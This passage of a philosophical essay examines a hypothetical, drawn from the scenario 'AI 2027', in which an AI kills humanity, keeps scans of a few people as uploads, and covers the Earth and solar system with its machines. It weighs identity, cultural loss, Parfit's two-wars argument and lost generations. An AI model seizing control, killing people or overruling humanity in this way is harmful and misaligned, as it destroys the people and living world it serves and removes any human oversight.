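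### Whether a few thousand scans would be enough

Suppose the AI scanned only 5,000 people before it stopped. That is one person in 1.6 million, so on any theory of identity nearly everyone has died. Whether humanity could continue is a separate question, since many peoples descend from a few founders.

A biological population has to reproduce, and estimates of the smallest number of people who could avoid eventually dying out range from about 150 to about 40,000. Uploads have no problem with inbreeding and need not age, and the AI could restore one from its file if something went wrong. In these respects, 5,000 uploads would be more secure than 5,000 castaways, as long as somebody maintained the computer.

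The 5,000 uploads would be a much poorer sample of human culture. People speak about 7,000 languages, so even if the AI had chosen native speakers who each had a different first language, it would have left out about 2,000 languages, and no upload would have anyone else to speak its first language with. If it had scanned the 5,000 people nearest to its laboratory, most of the world's religions, crafts and family histories might be missing. The uploads could learn about them from books if the AI had kept any.

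An AI could bring the population back to today's size by running one scan eight billion times, but it is doubtful that this would help. Everyone would remember the same childhood. By a simple count of living people, humanity would have recovered completely, but someone who thinks a person is a type, and each copy an instance of it, would count only one member. Most of us would probably feel that something had gone badly wrong, even if the copies later became different from one another.

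Torres describes Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people think that the greater difference is between peace and the war that kills 99 per cent. Parfit thought that the difference between the two wars was far greater, because the survivors of the first could have descendants for millions of years. The survivors matter so much in his example because they can rebuild. Archived scans cannot do this unless somebody else decides to run them, so comparing a few thousand scans to the surviving 1 per cent may overstate their importance. If nobody opens the archive, the outcome is like that of the war that kills everyone.

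### What is lost on every view

About 130 million babies are born each year. If nobody had attacked and births had continued at that rate for the 200 years that Ana's file was in storage, another 26 billion people would have lived. The AI could not scan them because they did not yet exist. Philosophers disagree about whether it is bad that these people were never born. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct, which kills people, from the state of being extinct, when no one is left to suffer. Some philosophers think that only the process is bad, since nobody can be harmed by never existing. Others think that the missing generations are by far the worst part. On either view, running the archive would bring back the generation that died but not the ones that would have followed it.

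The uploads might have descendants of a kind, by designing new minds or combining parts of their own, but only with the permission of whoever ran the computer. They would need the same permission for nearly everything else they might want. In *AI 2027*, the AI's machines have spread through the solar system by 2035 and turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the sun. Even a self-governing society of uploads would wake to find that the AI had already decided what to do with the planets and could overrule the society at any time. The uploads might live very well if the AI kept its word, but they would depend on it to do so.

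The living world would also be gone. By the end of the story, datacenters, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth's surface, and all that is left of the animals and plants is in the memory bank. The uploads could have a virtual forest, which might be enough for someone who valued forests only for the experience of walking in them, but would not be enough for someone who cared about the animals themselves or thought a wild forest was worth having even when nobody was there.
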